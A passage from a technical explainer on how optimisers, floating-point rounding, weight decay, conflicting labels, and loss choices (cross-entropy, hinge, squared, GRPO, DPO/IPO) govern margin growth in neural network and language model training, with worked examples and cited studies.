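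Training can also take extremely long to approach the homogenised network. In the example with a residual connection, the weights grow like the square root of log t, so a tenfold increase requires log t to grow a hundredfold. A network that has trained for a thousand steps would need about 10³⁰⁰ steps to reach that point, so the residual term would still substantially influence the function in any practical run.

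### How the optimiser sets the norm

Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given Euclidean length. Steepest descent generalises this by allowing other measures of length, or norms. If the norm is the largest absolute change in any weight, the result is sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the result is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient.

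In the training data from above, (2, 1) labeled plus and (−2, −1) labeled minus, both examples push the weights along (2, 1). Starting from zero, gradient descent follows that direction, while sign descent changes both weights by the same amount and so follows (1, 1).

| | Gradient descent, weights (2, 1) | Sign descent, weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin ÷ Euclidean length | 2.24 | 2.12 |
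| Smallest margin ÷ largest weight | 2.5 | 3 |
| Score on the unseen input (1, −1.5) | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Each method maximises the margin in its own norm, and they classify an input outside the training set differently. Sign descent gives the weaker feature as much weight as the stronger one.

Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, proved that the same principle holds in homogeneous networks. For steepest descent in any norm, the smoothed margin in that norm never decreases once the exponential loss is below 1, and the limiting directions are KKT points of the problem of maximising that margin. The proof assumes continuous time and training on the full dataset, and it does not extend to margins in other norms.

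Another experiment tested whether growth in the margin late in training improves predictions on new data. A small network with few nonzero weights labelled random inputs, and larger networks learned from those labels. Coordinate descent should suit this task because its norm favours sparse weights, and more of the networks trained with it from the start generalised well than of those trained with gradient descent. Switching from gradient descent to coordinate descent just after the network fitted the training data perfectly improved generalisation only marginally. In this experiment, the choice of optimiser mattered mainly before the network fitted the data.

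### Adam and Muon

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, G, and another of the squared gradient, V. It changes the weight by −ηG/(√V + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When a weight's gradient changes slowly, G is close to the gradient and √V is close to its absolute value, so G/(√V + ε) is close to 1 or −1 and Adam behaves like sign descent.

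*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, on a linear classifier, Adam without ε converges to the largest margin relative to the largest weight, called the max-norm margin. The learning rate must fall to zero, but slowly enough for its sum to be infinite. With a positive ε, Adam eventually favours the Euclidean margin instead, though this can happen late in training, as *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* describes.

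Tsilivis and colleagues saw both phases when they trained two-layer networks to tell two MNIST digits apart. With its default settings, Adam first raised the max-norm margin, as sign descent did. That margin fell and the Euclidean margin slowly rose only after the loss dropped below about 10⁻⁷. They concluded that sign descent better describes a typical run.

Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix stretches inputs by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Muon takes a running average of the gradient matrix and sets all the nonzero singular values of that average to 1. If the average gradient is 30 times as strong in one direction as in another, Muon moves the weights equally in both. Muon is steepest descent with momentum in the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of a matrix.

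*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the max-margin theory to both optimisers. Adam without ε converges to a KKT point of the max-norm margin problem. For Muon, the margin is measured relative to the largest spectral norm among the network's weight matrices. Engineers often use Muon for the matrices and Adam for the remaining weights, and this combination favours a large margin under a mixture of the two norms.

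These theorems have demanding assumptions:

- Training takes place in continuous time on the full dataset, with two classes.
- The network is homogeneous and smooth. Squared ReLU qualifies, but ordinary ReLU needs a further condition, which appeared to fail in their own experiments.
- The direction of the weights converges to one with a positive margin. Gronich and Vardi assume this for Adam and Muon, whereas Ji and Telgarsky proved convergence for gradient descent.
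- The learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), although its sum over time is infinite.

The last condition becomes stricter with depth. The learning rate must fall faster than 1/√t for a two-layer network and faster than t^(−0.98) for a 50-layer network. At 50 layers, few schedules satisfy the condition except those close to 1/t.

To test the predictions, Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to classify 2,048 MNIST digits as odd or even, with ε set to a negligible 10⁻²⁰. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin and Muon the largest spectral margin. Adam and Signum (sign descent with momentum) reached the largest max-norm margins. Ordinary ReLU networks followed the same pattern, so the smoothness condition may reflect the proof method more than a real difference in behaviour.

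### What mini-batches change

Most training calculates each step from a small batch of examples. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) cites a proof that gradient descent on a linear classifier still reaches the same max-margin direction if the steps are small enough. Sign descent is more sensitive to batching because it discards the size of each batch's gradient before gradients from different batches can add up.

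Li and colleagues give an example with two training points. With the small number in their construction set to 0.1, the points are (1, −0.1) labeled plus and (0.1, −1) labeled minus, and the weights (1, 1) classify both correctly. Sign descent that starts from zero and uses one example per step never classifies both correctly, whatever the step sizes. The first example always moves the weights in the direction (1, −1) and the second in the direction (−1, 1), so the weights stay on a line where the margin on one example is minus the margin on the other. If sign descent uses both examples at once, it classifies both correctly after one step.

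Momentum helps by averaging over batches. On linear classifiers with any number of classes, Li and colleagues proved that steepest descent with enough momentum comes close to the maximum margin in its own norm. Their guarantee requires

2(1 − β)k(k² − 1)R < γ,

where β is the momentum, k is the number of batches in one pass through the data, R is a bound on the size of the examples and γ is the maximum margin. Since γ cannot exceed 2R, the usual momentum of 0.9 allows at most two batches per pass, and 0.99 allows at most four. The condition is stricter than it needs to be, since in their experiments normalised gradient descent with a momentum of 0.99 approached the max-margin solution with ten batches per pass. They also proved that a correction based on the full gradient, recalculated once per pass, restores the full-batch result for any batch size, although convergence is slower.

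Small batches can also change which solution the optimiser favours. Li and colleagues analysed sign descent and normalised gradient descent with one example per step and no momentum, on data where each class has its own feature. The limiting direction depends on how many examples each class has, but not on the sizes of the examples. In full-batch gradient descent, by contrast, the influence of repeated examples eventually fades.

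Adam's bias also depends on batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) describes datasets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the Euclidean max-margin classifier, even without ε. It also includes a proof that Signum keeps its max-norm bias at any batch size, but Li and colleagues point out that the proof assumes the same batches recur in a fixed order.

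### How close the theory comes to language models

None of these theorems covers the usual way of training a language model. The table compares their main assumptions with a typical training run.

| | Model | Optimiser | Data per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and Li | Homogeneous network | Gradient descent | Full dataset |
| Cai and colleagues | Near-homogeneous network, without normalisation or softmax attention | Gradient descent | Full dataset |
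| Tsilivis and colleagues | Homogeneous network | Steepest descent in any norm, continuous time | Full dataset |
| Gronich and Vardi | Smooth homogeneous network | Adam without ε, or Muon, continuous time | Full dataset |
| Li and colleagues | Linear classifier | Steepest descent, including sign descent and Muon | Mini-batches |
| Typical language model | Transformer with normalisation and softmax attention | Adam with weight decay, or Muon | Mini-batches |

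Gronich and Vardi come closest to practice in the optimiser they study, Cai and colleagues in the architecture, and Li and colleagues in the batches, but no proof combines all three. The theorems also require a perfect fit to the training data, so they don't apply to pretraining.

The best-supported prediction for a language model is that cross-entropy should keep increasing the margins of the fine-tuning examples after the model has fitted them. With Adam, the max-norm margin is probably a better guide than the Euclidean one. The theory does not identify the function that the model will approach. All these results also describe weights that grow without limit, which weight decay prevents.

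## What limits margin growth in practice

In practice, a margin stops growing when the number format rounds the gradient to zero, weight decay cancels the gradient, the training data contain conflicting answers, or training ends. Conflicting answers limit most margins during language model pretraining. Repeated fine-tuning on a small set of examples comes much closer to the unlimited growth the theorems describe.

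### Rounding

The common 32-bit number format (fp32) keeps 24 significant binary digits. Adding anything smaller than about one part in 17 million to 1 therefore gives exactly 1, although the same format can hold numbers as small as 10⁻³⁸ on their own. This mismatch causes what Prieto and colleagues named softmax collapse. Barron and colleagues trace it through the standard software:

1. The software subtracts the largest logit from all the logits to prevent overflow. If the model is right, the correct answer's logit becomes 0 and contributes e⁰ = 1 to the softmax total.
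2. The wrong answers together contribute e^(−m), where m is the logit margin, so the total should be 1 + e^(−m).
3. Once e^(−m) is small enough, the total rounds to 1. The correct answer's probability comes out as exactly 1, and the loss and the gradient on the correct logit come out as exactly 0.
4. The software calculates each wrong answer's gradient without first adding it to 1, so these gradients stay positive until the margin reaches about 88.

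For example, logits of 9, −9 and −9 have a margin of 17.3. The true gradient with respect to the correct logit has size 3 × 10⁻⁸, but standard 32-bit software computes it as zero.

The threshold is the number of significant digits times log 2.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Margin at which collapse begins | Probability of a wrong answer at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 (16-bit) | 8 | 5.5 | 0.4% |
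| fp32 (32-bit) | 24 | 16.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| fp64 (64-bit) | 53 | 36.7 | 10⁻¹⁶ |

Language-model training often uses bf16 for most of its arithmetic but fp32 for the loss, in which case the relevant threshold is 16.6.

After collapse, gradient descent still pushes the wrong logits down, but without a matching push up on the correct one. The final layer has one weight vector per answer, and in exact arithmetic the pushes cancel, so the average of these vectors stays fixed. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that after collapse, this average drifts away from the average feature vector while the features drift the opposite way, and each drift strengthens the other until both grow exponentially. The drift shared by the weight vectors adds the same amount to every logit, so it does not raise any margin. Large weights and large logits are therefore poor evidence of large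 margins.

Under Adam, the drift can end in a sudden jump in the loss, called a slingshot spike. While almost all the gradients are close to zero, Adam's running average of squared gradients, V, shrinks. Eventually the drift or weight decay pulls an example's margin back below the threshold, and its gradient jumps from zero to about 10⁻⁷. Adam divides this gradient by the shrunken √V and takes a step about 40 to 50 times larger than the previous one, which can raise the loss to the level of random guessing. Liu and colleagues saw these spikes in all 20 of their CIFAR-10 runs with four architectures. A fifth architecture, ResNet18, had none, apparently because its error probabilities fell too fast for the drift to build up.

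There is strong evidence that rounding causes the spikes. Liu and colleagues eliminated them by calculating only the loss in 64 bits and, separately, by forcing the gradients to sum to zero. Barron and colleagues eliminated them by rearranging the formula so that e^(−m) isn't lost to rounding. Raising Adam's ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ also works, because it limits how much Adam can amplify a small gradient.

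Mini-batches usually hide the problem. When Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier on batches of 256, about half the examples had collapsed after a million steps. No spike appeared, because the other examples still had gradients, which kept V from shrinking too far.

Liu and colleagues consider the 64-bit threshold generally out of reach in training of normal length, but van den Beemt and colleagues trained a ResNet18 without normalisation layers that reached it within a million steps. Without these layers, residual connections make the network's outputs grow exponentially with depth.

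### Weight decay

Gradient descent with weight decay comes to rest when the push from the loss on each weight equals the pull of the decay, λw. Take a model with a single weight w whose margin is also w, and use the exponential loss. The balance is

e^(−w) = λw.

With weight decay λ = 0.01, the margin settles at 3.4, and with λ = 0.0001 it settles at 7.2. Making the decay a hundred times weaker adds only 3.8 to the margin because the loss gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows.

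Weight decay also stops the weights from turning all the way to the max-margin direction. In the two-point example from the linear case, a decay of λ = 0.0001 holds the two margins at about 8.5 and 9.0 and leaves the weights permanently 3.1° from that direction.

The balance is different under AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay. At each step AdamW subtracts η(G/(√V + ε) + λw) from each weight w, where G is the running average of the gradient. If the weights have stopped moving, G equals the current gradient g and √V equals its size, so

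|g| / (|g| + ε) = λ|w|.

With ε = 0, the left side would be 1 however small the gradient became, and each weight would keep growing until it reached 1/λ, which is usually very large. With a positive ε, the left side fades once the gradient falls well below ε, and the balance becomes |g| ≈ ελ|w|. Since the gradient shrinks like e^(−m), the margin stops at log(1/ε) plus a correction that depends on λ, the weights and the data. Barron and colleagues leave out the correction and predict

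m ≈ log(1/ε),

which is 18.4 at the default ε of 10⁻⁸.

They tested this on a small transformer that learned addition modulo 31, with λ = 1. The table gives the final margins under AdamW.

| ε | Predicted margin | Corrected loss formula | Standard formula, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 17.9 | 13.0 |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 27.4 | 15.1 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.8 | 36.8 | 12.7 |

In another test, with an optimizer closely related to Adam, the margins again levelled off near the predicted value with weight decay. Without decay, they passed log(1/ε) and kept rising. With decay but ε = 0, they rose to about 81, where the gradients became too small to represent in 32-bit format.

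The standard formula gives lower margins because training reaches the rounding threshold of 16.6 before it reaches equilibrium. At ε = 10⁻⁷ the equilibrium would be 16.1, just below the threshold, and Barron and colleagues report that training then settles without spikes. Liu and colleagues argue that weight decay makes slingshots rare by keeping margins below the threshold. They are probably right about most training, but the runs at the default ε are an exception.

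For larger models, 18.4 is only a rough guide. The correction contains −log(λ|w|), which is small when λ|w| is not far below 1. But a decay of λ = 1 is unusually strong, and with λ = 0.1 and a typical weight of 0.02, this term alone would add about 6 to the margin.

The equilibrium also takes a long time to reach, because weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction of only ηλ per step. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) gives a fairly ordinary recipe for fine-tuning small language models: three passes through 10,000 examples, 16 per step, with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. It uses no weight decay, but even λ = 0.1 would shrink the weights by less than 0.4% over the roughly 1,900 steps, so it would do little to limit the margins.

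### Conflicting answers

Suppose that one word follows a certain context 90% of the time and another word follows it 10% of the time. If the model gives the common word probability p and the rare word 1 − p, the average loss is

−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p).

The average loss is lowest at p = 0.9, where the margin between the two logits is log 9, or about 2.2. Widening the margin to 5 would raise the average loss from 0.33 to 0.51, because the loss would be much larger whenever the rare word occurred. A margin of 16.6 would be optimal only if the rare word occurred about once in 17 million cases. Label smoothing deliberately creates a finite optimum of this kind.

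Most datasets mix ambiguous examples with clear ones. In *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) proved that, for a binary linear classifier, any such dataset splits uniquely into a separable part and a remainder. An example belongs to the separable part if some weights give it a positive margin without giving any other example a negative one. Any weights that classify one of the remaining examples correctly misclassify another of them, so the loss on the remainder has a finite optimum.

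For example, suppose the data contain ten copies of (1, 0), nine labeled plus and one labeled minus, and one example (1, 1) labeled plus. The first weight converges to log 9, which gives (1, 0) a 90% probability of plus. The second weight affects only (1, 1) and grows like log t. The direction of the weights therefore converges to (0, 1), even though the first weight still determines the prediction for (1, 0). In general, the direction of the unbounded part converges to the max-margin direction for the separable examples, after removing any component they share with the ambiguous ones.

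Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, found a similar split for language. In his model, a fixed vector represents each context and gradient descent trains only the final layer. If two words follow the same context in the training data, the gap between their logits settles at the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. The gap between either of them and a word that never follows the context grows without limit, as the weights again grow in a max-margin direction. In the 90% example, the logits of both words keep rising relative to those of the rest of the vocabulary. The common word's logit margin still cannot settle above log 9, because the log-sum-exp includes the rare word's logit.

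The result requires a model flexible enough to match every frequency in the data. A model is flexible enough if its context vectors have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts, but a large language model's context vectors have thousands of dimensions, and it trains on far more contexts than that.

Long passages rarely occur twice word for word, so almost every long context in a training set has only one continuation. These continuations conflict only when the model can't tell their contexts apart. A model trained on each passage once has to treat similar passages alike, and their different continuations limit its margins. If it is trained on the same passage dozens of times, it can memorise the continuation, and the limit disappears.

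### Stopping early

Under plain gradient descent, margins on separable data grow like log t, so doubling the length of training adds only about 0.7. Many developers also stop training early or keep an earlier version of the model. For example, some fine-tuning runs in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) made six passes through the data and kept the version with the lowest validation cross-entropy on the answer letters. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so this choice favours a version from before the margins became larger than the model's accuracy justified.

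*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case where the labels are partly random, but the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, so some linear classifier fits every label, including the random ones. Gradient descent eventually finds such a classifier and keeps enlarging its margins. Its loss on new data then grows without limit, and its probabilities stay wrong by at least a fixed amount. If training stops at the right time, the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities approach the true ones as the number of training examples grows.

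Early stopping can also reduce the number of mistakes. For one class of these problems, Wu and colleagues proved that the avoidable error of any classifier that fits all the training labels falls no faster than 1/√(log n), where n is the number of examples. Going from a thousand examples to a trillion would only halve that bound. Their stopping time depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice, so practitioners usually use a validation set to decide when to stop.

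Stopping gradient descent after t steps from zero resembles adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss with λ = 1/(ηt), where η is the step size. For smooth convex losses and small enough steps, the two solutions differ in length by a factor of at most about 3.4 and in direction by at most 45°. A short run therefore limits the weights roughly as a strong penalty does.

### Where margins can keep growing

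Some margins become very large even though pretraining usually passes through most of its data only once or a few times and most next words are uncertain. Liu and colleagues trained a GPT model with 110 million parameters on web text, without weight decay. In each step, about 4,000 of the roughly 130,000 tokens (3%) had a loss of exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Many came from templates, such as "example.org" or forms that ask for a first and last name. Barron and colleagues call such extreme margins uncommon in standard large-scale training, which is consistent with finding them on a small minority of highly predictable tokens.

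Fine-tuning does not always produce large margins either. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied RoBERTa, an older language model, on a task where human annotators often disagree about the right label. With all its weights fine-tuned, the model gave its top answer an average probability of 0.96. A probability of 0.96 corresponds to a margin of only 3.2. With LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, the average probability was 0.80 or 0.76, depending on the size of those matrices.

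Repeating training examples makes a large difference. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on long written-out solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. Every run in the table had 51,200 updates, so runs with more passes used fewer examples.

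| Passes through the data | Number of examples | Training tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% |

The number of updates was the same throughout, so the repetition accounts for the perfect fit. These solutions were thousands of tokens long, and many of their words could easily have been different. Short answers with a fixed form should be even easier to fit perfectly. Token accuracy does not measure the size of the margins, which can keep growing after accuracy reaches 100%.

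Kopiczko and colleagues found that accuracy on new problems stopped improving at about this point, and they suggest using training-token accuracy to decide when to stop training. A developer following this advice would stop roughly where unlimited growth becomes possible. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, further training reduced average accuracy on new problems from 29.1% after 8 passes to 12.4% after 128.

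Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, deliberately fine-tuned several language models until the training loss was close to zero, using 20 passes over 2,000 short text sequences and no weight decay. The models also became much more confident on text they had not trained on. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the average probability of the top prediction on such text rose from 48% to 74%. The average loss on that text rose from 2.6 to 4.6, because the model now gave very low probabilities to many of the words that actually came next.

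## Objectives that stop once the model succeeds

Even on separable data, hinge loss, squared loss and label smoothing each have a point at finite weights where the gradient is zero, unlike ordinary cross-entropy. The exact gradient of a pass/fail reward fades in the same way as that of cross-entropy, even though the reward can never exceed 1. Updates still stop in common reinforcement-learning algorithms when every sampled attempt succeeds, because these algorithms estimate the gradient from only a few attempts.

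### Losses with a resting point

The table compares five losses for two classes. The push is minus the slope of the loss with respect to the margin m, so a positive push raises m and a negative one lowers it.

| Loss | Formula | Push at m = 0.5 | Push at m = 2 | Push at m = 10 | Where the push is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.378 | 0.119 | 0.0000454 | Nowhere |
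| Perceptron | max(0, −m) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any positive margin |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Any margin above 1 |
| Squared | ½(1 − m)² | 0.5 | −1 | −9 | Exactly 1 |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | cross-entropy with targets of 95% and 5% | 0.328 | 0.069 | −0.050 | Exactly 2.94 |

The perceptron loss penalises only wrong answers, and the hinge loss also penalises correct answers with a margin below 1. Once every example passes the threshold, the gradient is exactly zero and the weights stop changing. Nacson and colleagues note that gradient descent on the hinge loss typically stops at a finite point that depends on the starting weights.

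With the earlier training examples, (1, 0.5) labeled plus and (−1, 0.25) labeled minus, weights that start at (3, 4) give margins of 5 and 2. The hinge loss is already zero, so the weights never move, and the classifier keeps labeling the unseen input (1, −1) minus. If the weights start at zero and the steps are small, they stop near (1.02, 0.10), and the classifier labels that input plus. Cross-entropy eventually turns the weights towards (1, 0) from either start. The hinge loss is associated with large margins because of the support vector machine, which also minimises the length of the weights. That second objective is missing when gradient descent minimises the hinge loss alone.

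Squared loss has a single target for each margin and penalizes any margin that exceeds it. In this example, only the weights (1, 0) give both margins the target value of 1, so gradient descent converges to those weights from any starting point.

Label smoothing keeps cross-entropy but changes the target probabilities. With smoothing of 0.1 and ten classes, it spreads 10% of the probability evenly over all the classes, so the target is 0.91 for the correct answer and 0.01 for each wrong one. The gradient on each logit is the model's probability minus the target, which is zero only when the two match. The gap between the correct logit and each wrong one therefore stops at

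log(0.91/0.01) = log 91 ≈ 4.5.

The logit margin, which combines the nine wrong answers, stops at log(0.91/0.09), or 2.3. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, the gap to each wrong token would be 14.0, but the logit margin would stop at 2.2. Label smoothing also pushes all the wrong answers towards equal probability, which ordinary cross-entropy does not do.

### Pass/fail rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a grader scores them. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that succeeds with probability p has an average reward of p. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact gradient for a softmax model. The gradient for each answer's logit is the answer's probability multiplied by how far its reward is above or below the average.

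For a correct answer this is p(1 − p). It is also the rate at which the average reward rises with the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), which equal the margin m when there are two possible answers. In terms of m,

p(1 − p) = e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m))².

The corresponding push under cross-entropy is 1 − p. At p = 0.01, the push is 0.0099 under the reward and 0.99 under cross-entropy, so a reward gives little help to a model that nearly always fails. At p = 0.99, the two are almost the same, 0.0099 and 0.01. Both shrink like e^(−m), the exponential tail that the max-margin result for linear models relies on. Mei and colleagues proved that the shortfall in reward shrinks like 1/t and no faster, which is also the rate for the cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier.

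Adding an entropy bonus or a KL penalty can make the optimal log-odds finite. An entropy bonus rewards the model for keeping its answers varied. With weight τ, the optimal log-odds in the two-answer case are 1/τ, and Mei and colleagues showed that training with the exact gradient then approaches this optimum exponentially fast. A KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference model. With weight β, the optimum is 1/β above the reference model's log-odds, so β = 0.1 allows a rise of 10. Some training for long reasoning omits the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does so on the grounds that such a model may need to move far from its starting point.

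### Groups in which every attempt succeeds

A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to calculate the exact gradient, so developers estimate it from samples. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, takes several attempts at each problem and gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

It then raises the log-probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If every attempt succeeds, every reward equals the mean, so the group produces no update. For a model with p = 0.99, all eight attempts in a group succeed 92% of the time.

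If one attempt in eight fails, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each success gets +0.38. These figures come from dividing by eight when calculating the variance, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) does. Software that divides by seven gives −2.47 and +0.35.

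In the two-answer case, a success moves the log-odds by its advantage times (1 − p), and the failure moves them by its advantage times −p. The average over the eight attempts is

(7 × 0.38 × (1 − p) + 2.65 × p) / 8 ≈ 0.33.

The push from a group with one failure in eight does not depend on p. It is the same whether the model fails once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand, though such groups are much rarer in the second case.

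| Success probability | All eight attempts succeed | Average push from GRPO | Push from cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43% | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 0.026 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 99.2% | 0.0026 | 0.001 |

Sampling makes the push rarer but doesn't remove it on average. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives the objective that each algorithm follows on average. When the success rate p is near 1, its formula for groups of eight gives a push of √7 times the failure rate. With very large groups, the push approaches √(p(1 − p)), which fades even more slowly than the push from cross-entropy.

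The pressure ends only if a training run contains no failures. Suppose a model fails once in a million attempts and the run includes 1,000 groups of eight attempts. There is a 99.2% chance that every attempt succeeds and the reward never changes the weights. Cross-entropy on the same answers would change them slightly at every step.

This depends on subtracting the group mean. When REINFORCE, an older algorithm, weights each attempt by its raw reward, every success still raises the log-odds by 1 − p. Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers, also keeps raising the log-odds once all attempts succeed. Davis and Recht show that it approximately maximises log p, so on average it resembles cross-entropy.

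Groups that produce no update are common in practice. In *DAPO*, which used 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems the model solved on every attempt kept rising during training. *DAPO* therefore discarded groups that were all correct or all wrong and sampled other problems to fill the batch. This raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. With this step, training focuses on problems with mixed results, and problems the model consistently solves still produce no update.

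A developer could instead keep sampling attempts at the same problem until the model has both solved it and failed it. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the probability of success. This is about 100 at p = 0.99. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) trained a model to judge image quality. In 15.75% of its 20,832 groups, all attempts received the same reward, so the group gave no update. Resampling eliminated these groups but required 1.87 times as many attempts.

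In behaviour-compatible training, the model already behaves as intended on the training prompts. If every attempt earns full reward, GRPO's reward term contributes no gradient, although a KL penalty, weight decay or momentum from updates on other prompts can still change the weights.

### Preference training

Developers also train language models on preferences, where a rater picks the better of two responses to a prompt. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) applies the logistic loss to these choices. Let ρ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, less the same difference under a reference model, which is usually the model before this training. The loss is

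log(1 + e^(−βρ)),

so βρ acts as the margin. With β = 0.1, a margin of 5 requires ρ to reach 50. If the preferences are consistent and the model is flexible enough to fit them all, no finite ρ minimises the loss.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, criticised DPO because it can drive a response's probability to zero however strong its KL penalty is. The theory behind DPO includes this penalty to keep the model close to the reference, but it also assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response equal the difference between the two rewards. If one response always wins, that difference must be infinite, which outweighs any penalty, and the losing response ends up with probability zero.

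The raters in a dataset can all prefer the same response even when people in general disagree. If 80% of people prefer one response, three raters will all choose it about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that training a separate reward model avoids much of the problem in practice, because regularisation keeps its rewards finite.

Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), uses a squared loss with a finite target:

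(ρ − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ is the strength of the penalty. For two responses that start out equally likely, the preferred one ends with a probability of 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. In a test with three consistently ranked responses and 18,000 training steps, DPO drove the probability of the top response towards 1 at every τ they tried. IPO kept the probabilities close to the reference when τ was large. These were tiny models with one adjustable number per response, trained for much longer than most preference training would last.

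Later evidence from language models is mixed. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared logistic, hinge, squared and other losses on a summarisation task. With β tuned, each loss reached a similar peak quality at a similar distance from the reference model. In one set of tests, the squared loss did best at a β of about 1 and the logistic loss at about 10. Tang and colleagues also point out that real preferences are almost never unanimous, which gives the logistic loss a finite optimum. However, *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* found an advantage for IPO's squared loss on a summarisation task. A finite target may help, but tuning the penalty and stopping in time seem to achieve much of the same effect.

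A large preference gap does not guarantee that the chosen response is likely, because the gap also widens when the rejected response becomes less likely. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a DPO-style loss to prefer routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but never generated a correct route.

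### The same separator without endless pressure

Squared loss has a finite target, yet in the two-example dataset it also leads to the max-margin direction, with weights (1, 0). A large margin in this dataset therefore doesn't require a loss that keeps pushing the weights to grow, as cross-entropy does. Squared loss also converges much faster. In continuous time, the distance from (1, 0) shrinks about a million-fold by t = 50, whereas under cross-entropy the angle to the max-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log t.

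The two losses give the same direction here because both examples are support vectors, with a margin of exactly 1 in the support vector machine solution. Adding an easier example, (3, 0) labeled plus, makes the directions differ. The max-margin direction stays at (1, 0), where the new example has a margin of 3. Squared loss penalizes that margin for exceeding 1, so its solution moves to (0.44, 0.44), which is 45° away.

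With many more features than examples, agreement can become the normal case. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, studied linear classifiers whose features are random Gaussian numbers. If the features are independent and equally variable, every one of the n training examples is a support vector with probability at least 1 − 2/n, provided that the number of features d satisfies

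d > 10n log n + n − 1.

For 100 examples, about 4,700 features are enough. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so raising the margin on one example hardly affects the margins on the others. The shortest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 then give each of them exactly 1. Gradient descent on squared loss, starting from zero, finds the same weights.

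In their simulations, every example became a support vector in cases their theorem did not cover. Hsu and colleagues later tightened the conditions, and *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (2023) extends the result to kernels and structured features. Muthukumar and colleagues also cite experiments by Hui and Belkin on modern neural networks, in which squared loss and cross-entropy gave similar results and squared loss did better on most classification tasks.

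These results weaken the case that what matters is cross-entropy's gradient never reaching zero, at least for linear models with many features. A loss whose gradient does reach zero can produce the same classifier as cross-entropy. The results are weaker evidence about networks that learn their own features, since two losses could lead to different features and still give similar accuracy.

A finite target for the output also does not guarantee that a transformer's parameters stay finite. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, trained simplified attention models with squared loss to find a matching item earlier in a sequence and copy the item after it. Attention uses a softmax to divide its weight among the items, and no finite logits can put all the weight on one item. In runs that reached a very small loss, the attention parameters kept growing and their direction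 aligned with a max-margin separator. Gonon and colleagues proved this alignment, with logarithmic growth, for runs in which the loss goes to zero and some further technical conditions hold.

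## Rescaling the logits versus changing the computation

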